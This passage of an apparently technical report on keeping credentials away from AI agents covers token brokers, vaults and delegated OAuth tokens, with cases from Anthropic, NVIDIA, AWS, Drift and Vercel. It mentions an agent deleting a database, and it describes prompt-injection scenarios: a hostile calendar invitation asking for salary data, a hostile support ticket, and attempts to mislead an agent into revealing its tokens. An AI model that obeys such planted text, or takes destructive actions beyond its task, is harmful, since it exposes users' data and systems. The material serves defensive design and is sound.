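3. The request leaves the sandbox through the broker, which checks the destination.
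4. If the destination is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub accepts the token and returns the bug report. The broker passes it to the program, and the harness adds the program's output to the model's messages.

Programs normally encrypt such requests so that only the service can read them. The broker has to decrypt a request to find the placeholder, then encrypt it again for GitHub, so the broker can read everything that passes through it.

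| Party | What it can see | Does it see the real token? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own tool call and the program's output | No |
| Code in the sandbox | The placeholder, the request and the reply | No |
| Broker | The whole exchange | Yes |
| GitHub | The request and the token, but usually not which stage sent it | Yes |

The program needs no changes because it handles the placeholder exactly as it would a token. This is probably one reason the design has caught on.

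### How Anthropic moved its tokens

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers on Anthropic's infrastructure. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version put everything in one container, including the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote. An attacker who misled Claude into reading its own environment could use the tokens found there to start new sessions without the first session's restrictions.

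Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and getting text back. The session log is also outside the container, so code in the sandbox can't alter it. The model can now start before a container is ready, so the median delay before the first output fell by about 60%.

Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox in two ways. For a code repository, setup software uses that repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox before the agent starts. It also configures Git so the agent can fetch and submit changes without handling the token. For other tools, Anthropic keeps the customer's tokens in a vault. When Claude calls a tool through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside services, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential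 from the vault and contacts the service, so neither Claude nor the harness receives the credential.

The repository arrangement is harder to assess. Anthropic writes that setup wires the token into Git's local configuration and that code in the sandbox can't reach any token. Git can store a token in a plain settings file beside the code, which is how leftover tokens became readable in the GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true if something outside the sandbox supplies the token during each transfer, but the post doesn't describe such a component.

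Anthropic later extended the vault to keys for command-line programs, using placeholders that stand in for the keys. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers register each key along with the domains it can be sent to.

A customer needs narrow tokens as well as the vault. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrow tokens instead, but objected that this assumes limits on what Claude can do with them, and those limits may not hold as Claude improves. That is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox. But a more capable model may also find more uses for whatever the proxy lets it do, and the proxy doesn't reduce a token's permissions.

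### What outsiders found in Managed Agents

Pluto Security tested the service from inside its sandbox during the public beta. *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, the company's report, states that secrets in the vault never entered the sandbox. The agent's permitted tools could still be misused, and any token that a customer had put in a prompt, a mounted file or an ordinary environment variable could still be read.

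The sandbox did contain one working credential, a pass for the proxy that handled all outgoing network traffic. Any program in the sandbox could read the pass, but the proxy refused it when Pluto tried it from a different container. That restriction made it much less dangerous than a bearer token, which works from anywhere. The pass still revealed the customer's organization ID and every address the sandbox could contact. The list of addresses was longer than Pluto expected because Anthropic had added six of the hosts it uses for its own operations to the one Pluto had allowed.

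In these tests, the system enforced its network restrictions even when Pluto removed the proxy settings, and a firewall blocked the local service that gives cloud machines their identities. When Pluto tried prompt injection, the model refused, but Pluto saw no sign of a separate filter that would have stopped the attempt if the model had complied.

The default settings were much looser than the architecture. An agent built from the quickstart guide could use all eight built-in tools without a person's approval and could contact almost any address on the internet. Tools connected through MCP did require approval by default.

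Loose network settings are riskier when a broker replaces placeholders with real keys. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an "unrestricted" option for a stored key, which lets Anthropic substitute the real secret in requests to any host that the sandbox's network policy permits. If a customer chose this option and also left the network open, the broker could send the key to a stranger's server. Each key therefore needs its own short list of approved addresses.

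### Where Vercel and NVIDIA draw the boundary

Vercel, which hosts web applications, published its own advice in February 2026 in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026). Ubl and Arora distinguish the agent, its secrets, the code it generates and the file system around them. They trust the harness as they would any other server program, because developers wrote and reviewed it, but they don't trust the generated code, which nobody has seen before it runs. The four arrangements they describe differ in what the generated code can do with the harness's keys and with keys meant for its own use.

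| Arrangement | Harness's keys | Keys meant for generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | Can copy and use them | Can copy and use them |
| Broker, but no separation | Can use them through the broker | Can use them through the broker |
| Harness and generated code on separate machines | No access | Has none |
| Separate machines and a broker | No access | Can use them through the broker |

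Ubl and Arora recommend the last arrangement and call it the strongest. They are right about code that has to contact a service, but the third arrangement gives less authority to code that only needs to run tests, because there is no broker whose keys the code could misuse. The second row also shows why putting a whole agent in one sandbox isn't enough. The sandbox protects the company's other machines, but code the agent has just written can still make any request that the harness can.

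NVIDIA's OpenShell usually runs the agent and the code it writes in the same sandbox. It limits the risk by making the operator declare which credentials each sandbox may use. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces least-privilege credential scoping* (March 2026) says that OpenShell injects only the declared credentials and purges them when it deletes the sandbox. Read literally, this would mean that real keys for services such as GitHub are in the sandbox while it runs. Purging them wouldn't then stop someone from using a copy already taken out of the sandbox, because deleting a sandbox doesn't revoke a token.

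NVIDIA's current documentation, *Providers*, describes a safer design. OpenShell puts placeholders for keys in the sandbox, and its proxy makes two separate checks before using a key. It checks whether the network policy lets the program contact the destination, and whether the key belongs with the request's host, port and path. If a program sends a GitHub placeholder to another permitted website, the request fails the second check and the proxy refuses it without forwarding anything.

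An agent in OpenShell can still use every credential attached to its sandbox, and so can code it has just downloaded, unless the policy on programs blocks this. If the company ran its reader, editor and publisher in one sandbox, the reader could send requests with the publisher's placeholder. To prevent this, the company would need three sandboxes, each with one declared credential.

Placeholders also don't work with every program. OpenShell's proxy can replace them in most parts of a web request, but not in cookies, and it can't replace them at all in traffic it can't read as HTTP. Programs that call Amazon's cloud use a secret key to sign each request instead of sending the key, so OpenShell signs the request again with the real key. A developer whose program uses an unsupported method may be tempted to put the real key back in the sandbox.

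The proxy also doesn't alter replies, so if an agent can ask a service to create a new key, the service's reply could bring a real credential into the sandbox. An operator would have to prevent this by denying the agent permission to create keys.

### Stealing a key and misusing it in place

A working broker prevents an agent, or someone who has misled it, from copying a key and using it elsewhere or after the session ends. It doesn't prevent harmful requests to a permitted service during the session, as Ubl and Arora state about their own product. *Caging the Agents*, an account of agents in a healthcare deployment, similarly says that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy but not to the keys behind it.

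Suppose the company's editor has a GitHub token that can read 40 repositories and write to one of them. The editor's job is to fix a bug in that one repository. The job takes an hour, but the token is valid for 90 days.

| | Token in the sandbox | Broker checks only the host | Broker checks the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories the editor can read | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Repositories it can write to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
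| Can it copy the token? | Yes | No | No |
| Where the access works | Anywhere | Through the broker | Through the broker |
| How long the access lasts | Up to 90 days | One hour | One hour |

With the token in its sandbox, the editor has 41 permissions, 40 to read and one to write, but the job needs only two. A broker that checks only the host doesn't remove any of them, because all 41 involve the same host. In the effective-authority formula, the permissions move from the readable credentials $C$ to the unchecked deputies $D$, so the total stays the same. The broker does reduce how long the access lasts, from as much as 2,160 hours to one, and the number of places from which anyone can use it.

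How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm happens. It helps a lot against a thief who sells the token or returns to it next month, but little against an agent that downloads all 40 repositories in ten minutes. If the repository the agent can write to is public, it could also publish the private code there, a leak like the one in Noma's GitLost test. A broker that checked only the host would also have forwarded the single request the PocketOS agent used to delete its database.

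The broker that checks operations reduces the 41 permissions to the two the job needs. The editor can still write bad code into the one repository it is supposed to change, and only a later review can catch that. GitHub could achieve the same reduction by issuing a token for that repository alone. That token could still be copied if it were kept in the sandbox, so it works best behind a broker.

### Checking the operation

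A broker that checks operations needs rules that describe them. Some web services put the repository and the action in the address of each request, where a broker can easily check them. Others accept every request at one address and read the action from the body, so the broker has to parse the body as well.

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that keeps keys outside the agent's sandbox. An agent first asks for permission to take a specific type of action, such as sending a certain type of request to one path on one server. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only within that agent's session, for a limited time and number of uses. On each use, the broker checks the request's method, host, path and size, and compares its body with an approved format. It adds the key only if every check passes.

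CapSeal logs in to remote machines for the agent, runs approved commands and returns their output. The monitor in OpenSSH instead keeps the key private and provides signatures on request. Jin and colleagues rejected that design for CapSeal because an agent that can obtain signatures can still log in and do things that nobody approved. Signing is safer in OpenSSH because a login follows a fixed sequence of steps, which an agent's work doesn't.

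In scripted tests, prompts that asked for an API key always obtained it from two systems that gave the agent the key directly, and never from CapSeal. CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request on the same machine. Jin and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the agent to make forbidden requests, but none succeeded against any system, including the two with no broker, so it is unclear whether CapSeal's operation checks stopped anything.

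McKerchar distinguishes two designs. In *credential isolation*, the agent writes the request and a proxy adds the key. In a *sealed tool*, the agent picks a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program writes the request. A compromised agent might get a proxy that doesn't check destinations to send a key to the wrong address, but it can't control the address a sealed tool uses. Sealed tools are less flexible because somebody has to define every operation in advance and the agent can't explore a new service on its own. McKerchar suggests sealing the three to five most sensitive connections and using ordinary proxies for the rest.

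A tool that keeps its key hidden from the agent can still give the agent too much access. Ubl and Arora give the example of a support agent that looks up customer records. If the tool accepts any customer number, a hostile message could lead the agent to look up someone else's record. They recommend a tool that works only for the customer the agent is serving.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault sold by their employer, Corvic. All 16 checks gave the expected result. For example, code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub but couldn't find the key in its environment, and the vault didn't send the key to unrelated websites. Separately, one connection failed because someone had configured the vault to put the key in the wrong part of the request, which kept the agent from doing its job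 but didn't leak any secrets.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs to 25. Their rating for a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the example of the 40 repositories. Corvic has an incentive to promote vaults, yet its researchers conclude that a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient".

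### Cloud credentials within reach at AWS

A managed sandbox can be well isolated and still contain a valuable credential. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a sandbox called Code Interpreter. Customers can attach a role to it so that code inside can use other AWS services, and AWS then supplies temporary credentials for that role.

In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in the AgentCore software that developers use to install packages in the sandbox. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that the software didn't check package names strictly enough, so someone who could influence a name could run commands in the sandbox and read the credentials of any AWS role attached to it. This required a vulnerable version of the software and outside input that reached the installer.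 The flaws didn't break the sandbox's isolation. The role's permissions determined what an intruder could do next, and BeyondTrust warned that the activity might look normal in AWS's logs.

AWS fixed the first flaw in April. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the researcher, Sergio Garcia, then found a way past the new check, and that AWS released a second fix in July. AWS's bulletin on the second flaw, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), advises customers to upgrade or, if they can't, to keep untrusted or model-written package names away from the installer. The bulletin describes the problem as running commands inside the sandbox and doesn't mention the role's credentials. On credentials, BeyondTrust advises attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS, and otherwise giving the role as few permissions as possible.

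The credentials were temporary, but a thief could still use them until they expired. A broker that signed requests outside the sandbox, as OpenShell's does, would have left no credentials in the sandbox to copy. However, an intruder could still have used the role's permissions while the session lasted.

Another security company, Zenity, reported in October that a chat with a single publicly available AgentCore agent was enough to obtain its AWS credentials (Cornelißen, 2026, *AgentCorruption*). The default role allowed those credentials to access every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored API keys. Zenity says AWS made the credentials harder to obtain in February and reduced the default role's permissions between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't regard the problem as a vulnerability.

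The agents were separate programs, but the default gave them the same level of access before any customer made a choice. In early December, AWS previewed a system that gives each agent its own identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

### All the keys in one place

A broker gathers keys that used to be scattered, so an intruder who takes it over may get them all. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, for instance, describes the OpenShell gateway in NemoClaw as "the only system of record" for stored credentials. Jin and colleagues concede that their own broker "remains a high-value target". Centrally stored credentials have been compromised before. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's June 2024 disclosure of unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their Spaces. Attackers have also stolen tokens in bulk from services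 that connect companies' software.

Without a broker, however, the keys are in sandboxes that run unreviewed code. A broker can be a small program that never runs the agent's code, which makes it easier to defend, but it still has to process requests from that code. OpenAI's Artifactory also processed such requests, and its signing key was within reach of the part that served the agents. It is therefore safer to separate the proxy that reads requests from the vault that stores keys, as Anthropic does. How much this helps depends on what the vault will release. An intruder in the proxy gets everything if the vault releases whatever the proxy requests, but only the credentials for sessions now running if the vault releases nothing else. Anthropic doesn't say in its post which applies.

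Another reply is to run several brokers. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a deployment with one beside each agent. As described, though, each broker holds all the credentials, including those for the model, GitHub and Google's cloud. An attacker who took over one could then gain as much access as from a central broker, and would have more brokers to target. Separate brokers help if the company also divides the keys, so that the reader agent's broker has only the key for the bug tracker, though brokers that run the same software still share its flaws.

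Short lifetimes limit the value of a key that leaks from a broker's traffic or logs. OpenShell can keep the long-lived secret in its gateway, which uses it to obtain temporary tokens for requests. But expiry doesn't stop someone who controls the source of new tokens, as with the stolen signing keys at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Grants for a single session, like CapSeal's handles, limit what each agent can ask a broker to do, but their protection depends on who can start a session. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki pointed out in April 2026 that everyone with API access to a Managed Agents workspace could use any credential stored there. One employee could start a session with a colleague's vault and read the colleague's Notion pages, even though Notion would have refused that employee direct access. The broker would keep the colleague's token secret but act as a confused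 deputy. The vault also could not narrow a token's permissions, so a session using a Slack token that allowed reading and posting could do both. hi120ki's remedy is to keep ordinary users out of Anthropic's console and give them a separate page that connects each person only to their own vault.

Some proposals are meant to make stored keys useless to an intruder. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would keep each agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people, and have a person sign a statement of what the agent may do. McKerchar describes a broker that stores a key in encrypted form and can't decrypt it until a person approves each request with a fingerprint or similar check, so copying the broker's files wouldn't be enough to use the key. Approving every request would be unworkable for the company's editor, which contacts GitHub all day, but it would suit the publisher, since an employee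 already has to approve each release.

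## Delegated tokens along a chain of agents and tools

Many of the tokens that brokers hold are *delegated tokens*, which let an agent act for a particular person within stated limits. A service usually issues one when someone connects an agent to their email or their company's sales records. Those limits can loosen as the agent hands work to other agents and tools, and anyone who steals the token gets whatever access it still allows. In 2025 and 2026, human attackers stole tokens from two AI products and used them to get into other companies' systems.

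### How a user lends access to an agent

Most services issue delegated tokens through OAuth. Surapani and colleagues use the example of a person who asks an AI assistant to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". To pay for the flight, the assistant needs access to the person's account at a payment service. It would typically get that access like this:

1. The assistant's software opens the payment service's authorization page in the user's browser and lists the access it wants.
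2. The user signs in and approves the list on a consent screen. The assistant never sees the password.
3. The payment service's *authorization server*, the program that issues tokens, sends a one-time code back through the browser.
4. The assistant's software exchanges the code for an *access token*, which it attaches to each request it makes.

Three properties limit an access token. Its *scope* lists the kinds of operation it permits, its *audience* is the service meant to accept it, and its *expiry* is when it stops working. The authorization server may also issue a *refresh token*, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The software can therefore keep its access for months even if each access token lasts only an hour.

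Scopes are usually broad. A scope that permits sending email doesn't limit the recipients or the task. The user in the example wanted one flight, but a scope for making payments would cover any purchase.

### Three ways the access widens

Suppose the assistant gives the booking to a sub-agent, which calls a payment tool. The user's permission now has to travel along a chain of three programs.

The simplest method is for each program to pass the same token to the next. If the token also permits refunds, the payment tool can issue refunds, although it only needed to make one payment. In the effective-authority formula, passing the token adds it to the readable credentials $C$ of every program that receives it.

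Alternatively, the company that runs the assistant could give the payment tool a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. If that account can charge any customer's card, the payment service can't check whether the customer agreed to a particular payment. Any agent that can call the tool could then use it to charge a customer who never agreed.

Surapani and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS platform. Each agent acts under an AWS role, and the logs attribute every call to that role but don't identify the person behind it. When one agent calls another, it uses the permissions the company gave the role, which aren't narrowed to fit the user's request. The review also cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

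Keeping the user's identity doesn't solve this by itself. ServiceNow's agents ran with the rights of whoever had started the job, so they acted on a hostile support ticket with an administrator's access.

A broad consent that outlasts its task can also be misused. Suppose a user approves payments so that an assistant can book a flight to Tokyo, and the assistant still has that permission a month later. If something misleads the assistant then, or it misbehaves, the payment service will receive a valid token that the user did approve. Expiry dates are a poor fit because the permission should end when the task is done, not at a preset time.

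### Drift: one supplier's store of customer tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens for the systems customers connected it to, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. According to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop, an intruder stole these tokens from Drift's AWS environment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the same intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. When CyberScoop published its article, Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment.

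*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, not because of a flaw in its core platform.

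Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the intruder couldn't use them to read mail in an organization's other accounts.

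Human attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, carried out this theft. Google doesn't suggest in its account that Drift's model misbehaved or that anyone misled it. The attackers didn't need the model, because the tokens worked without it. Short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, since the attackers also stole refresh tokens.

### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

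The second incident began with access granted to a consumer workspace that Context.ai released in June 2025, in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant this access.

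Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, hired investigators, and shut down both the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment wouldn't have cancelled those tokens.

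According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could then list and decrypt customers' environment variables, except those marked "sensitive". Vercel stores sensitive variables in a form that can't be read back as plain text, as SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) explains.

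That protection depended on customers marking the right variables. Vercel told them to replace any API keys, database credentials or signing keys that they had left unmarked. It warned that deleting a project wouldn't cancel a stolen key.

Vercel hasn't said how many customers were affected. It first reported a limited subset of customers and later added a small number of accounts. Context.ai's app had hundreds of users across many organisations, so other companies may also have been exposed. Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

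A human attacker was responsible here too, and neither company blames a model. The case also shows that a token's effective authority can far exceed its scope. The employee consented to access to Google Workspace, and no consent screen could have warned that this might expose the secrets of Vercel's customers. It did because the attacker could use control of the employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account.

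### Binding a token to one service

*Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now has rules against passing one token down a chain. When an agent's software requests a token, it must name the MCP server where the token will be used. The authorization server can then issue a token with the MCP server as its audience, and the MCP server must reject any token meant for a different service.

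A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often needs to contact another service. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received and requires it to use a separate token from the other service's authorization server. In the flight example, the payment service would reject the assistant's token for a booking tool, so an intruder who stole that token from the tool couldn't spend money with it directly.

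The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding a token can bypass limits and checks along the way and cause the final service to log the wrong caller.

These rules have gaps. The booking tool still has its own token for the payment service, and it can become a confused deputy if it doesn't check what callers ask for. Not all authorization servers support binding a token to an audience. Authorization is also optional in MCP. Tool servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine are supposed to get their credentials from the environment, where other code may be able to read them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the rules cover only the step from an agent's software to a tool, so they don't narrow the access that one agent gives another.

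Audience checks would not have stopped the attackers in the Drift case either, because they used the stolen tokens at the services that were supposed to accept them. A *proof-of-possession* token would have been harder to misuse, because it works only for a program that can prove it has the matching private key. This protection requires keeping the key where the thief can't reach it.

The July revision also deals with authorization servers that an attacker controls. An agent's software identifies itself with its own credentials when it asks for tokens. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), it must not reuse those credentials with a different authorization server. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that when a response names the authorization server, the software must also check that name. This helps prevent the software from sending a code issued by a legitimate server to one that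 an attacker controls.

MCP tries to keep scopes small as well. A tool server can specify the scopes that an operation needs, and the agent's software should request only those. If a later operation needs more, the server refuses it and lists what is missing, and the software can ask the user to approve a larger scope. This refusal is an enforced check. But the new request should also include all the scopes from earlier requests, so that the agent doesn't lose access it might still need. If $S_n$ is the requested scope after the $n$th increase and $R_n$ is what the new operation requires, then

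$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup R_n$$

The scope can grow this way but never shrink. An agent that reads files on Monday, sends an email on Tuesday and deletes a record on Wednesday could do all three on Thursday, whatever the task. The user has approved each addition, but the result is much like approving all three at once. A developer could avoid this by requesting a new token for each task, but the user would then see more consent screens.

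The starting scope can also be too large. If a tool server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the agent's software requests every scope the server advertises. That list is supposed to contain only basic scopes, but the protocol's guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

### Recording both the user and the agent

A separate standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, deals with the loss of the user's identity. It lets a program give an authorization server one token and get back another suited to the next step. The new token can have a narrower scope and a different audience.

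It can also record who is acting. With *impersonation*, the new token makes the request look as if it came from the user, while with *delegation* it names both the user and the program acting for them. With delegation, the payment service could let a user spend any amount directly but limit the assistant to $1,500, and its logs would show which of them made each payment.

Longer chains are harder to handle. If the sub-agent exchanges the assistant's token, the new token can name the sub-agent as the current actor and list the assistant as an earlier one. But earlier actors "remain informational only", according to a draft published through the IETF, which develops many internet standards. A service therefore can't rely on them when deciding whether to allow a request.

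*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of that draft, proposes common rules for preserving and checking the chain. It defines six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and whether the service can verify the chain cryptographically. A full chain helps with audits but also lets every service see which other parties took part. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for people across several organisations. That version expired on 1 November.

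These drafts aren't standards, and much of the surrounding work is unfinished too. When Surapani and colleagues checked on 16 August 2026, OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's rules are based, was still a draft, and the group writing it aimed to submit it for approval in December. A broader proposal for identifying and authorizing AI agents had no IETF working group supporting it.

The review also covers a 2026 concept paper from a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency. The paper says companies' audit systems weren't built for chains of agents, and it calls for logs that the agents can't alter. It is an early document and doesn't set a standard.

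Better records make misuse easier to trace, but they don't prevent it. In the Drift case, a token identifying both the customer and Drift would still have worked for the thief, and the logs would have listed Drift as the actor.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at every handover. A *macaroon* is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The service that issues it starts with an identifier and uses a secret key $k$ to calculate a signature:

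$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathrm{id})$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. To add a restriction $c_i$, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The holder passes on the identifier, the restrictions and the newest signature. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, but removing one would require an earlier signature, which the recipient doesn't have and can't calculate. The service holds $k$, so it can recalculate the series of signatures and confirm that nobody has removed or changed anything. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

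In the flight example, Surapani and colleagues set a limit of $1,500, and the cheapest fare is $847. With some invented details added, the chain could work like this:

| Handover | Restrictions added | What the new holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | Airlines only; at most $1,500; expires in one hour | Pay any airline up to $1,500 |
| Assistant to booking sub-agent | One named airline; at most $847; expires in ten minutes | Pay that airline up to $847 |
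| Sub-agent to payment tool | One booking number; one payment; expires in two minutes | Pay for that booking once |

If something misled the sub-agent into adding a restriction of "at most $5,000", the spending limit would not rise, because the payment service would apply all three limits and $\min(1500, 847, 5000) = 847$. The service's software enforces the limit whatever the models decide.

The holder of a token still decides whether to narrow it before passing it on. The assistant could pass on its own $1,500 token carelessly or because it was misled, so it is safer to have ordinary software narrow the token and pass it on. The assistant also keeps its wider token, which a sub-agent running in the same program might be able to read.

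The payment service also has to keep a record of what it has already approved. Otherwise, the payment tool could use its one-payment token twice. Similarly, if the assistant gave two sub-agents an $847 token each, both tokens would be within the $1,500 limit, but together they would allow $1,694. Surapani and colleagues describe a related gap for information: an agent may be allowed to use each of several sources, but by combining them it may learn something its task didn't call for. They found no mechanism that limits this according to the task.

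Restrictions work only if the service can check them. The table doesn't mention Tokyo or next Tuesday because a payment service may see only the airline and the amount. The airline would have to check the destination and date. *Biscuit* tokens make it easier for several services to check the same token. Each token contains rules in a small policy language, and a service can verify the token without the issuer's secret key.

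The user might also cancel the trip while the sub-agent is working. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw permission from a whole chain partway through a task. With the short expiry times in the table, the payment tool's token would stop working within two minutes, but the payment could already have gone through.

### From a sentence to a scope

The user never mentioned $1,500, so someone or something had to turn "the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday" into a spending limit and decide whether the request covered a checked bag or a flight with two stops. A model could draft these rules, but Surapani and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the model would be setting the limits on its own access. Text that misled the model could also lead it to write a broader scope. This is a serious problem for the earlier argument that software can compute an agent's permissions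 from the wording of its task.

The review considers three ways around this. The system could show the user a draft scope in plain language to approve or narrow, but this takes the user's time and attention. A company could prepare templates for common tasks, which are easier to check but less flexible. Researchers could try to define a formal translation from ordinary language into permissions, but nobody has yet produced one with guarantees. Templates seem the best fit for a pipeline because its stages have fixed jobs.

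A scope can also be too narrow. If the fare rises from $847 to $861 before the sub-agent pays, the payment service will refuse a booking that the user would probably want. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always leave out these false refusals. A system that refused every request would block every attack but be useless, so they want researchers to report both attacks blocked and legitimate work refused on the same set of tasks.

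The assistant could respond to a refusal by asking the user for more access, but frequent requests may lead users to approve carelessly, as in CaMeL. Users may also choose an option such as "remember my approval", which restores the broad consent that the narrow scope was meant to replace. MCP's guidance recommends that tool servers request related scopes together to reduce the number of prompts, but an agent may then get some access before it needs it.

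Surapani and colleagues would let an agent do low-risk reading with a narrow token and prompt the user only for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Each prompt would show the exact action and the material that led to it, and the user could approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

In one example, an assistant is asked to summarise a week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The user granted access only to read the calendar, so software blocks both the salary lookup and the email without having to recognise the instruction as an attack. The user can then review the refusal and confirm or override it.

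This is a worked example, not a test with real users, and the review leaves open how often a system should ask the user. The wording probably matters too, since most travellers can decide whether to pay $14 more for a flight, but few could judge a request for a scope called "payments.write".
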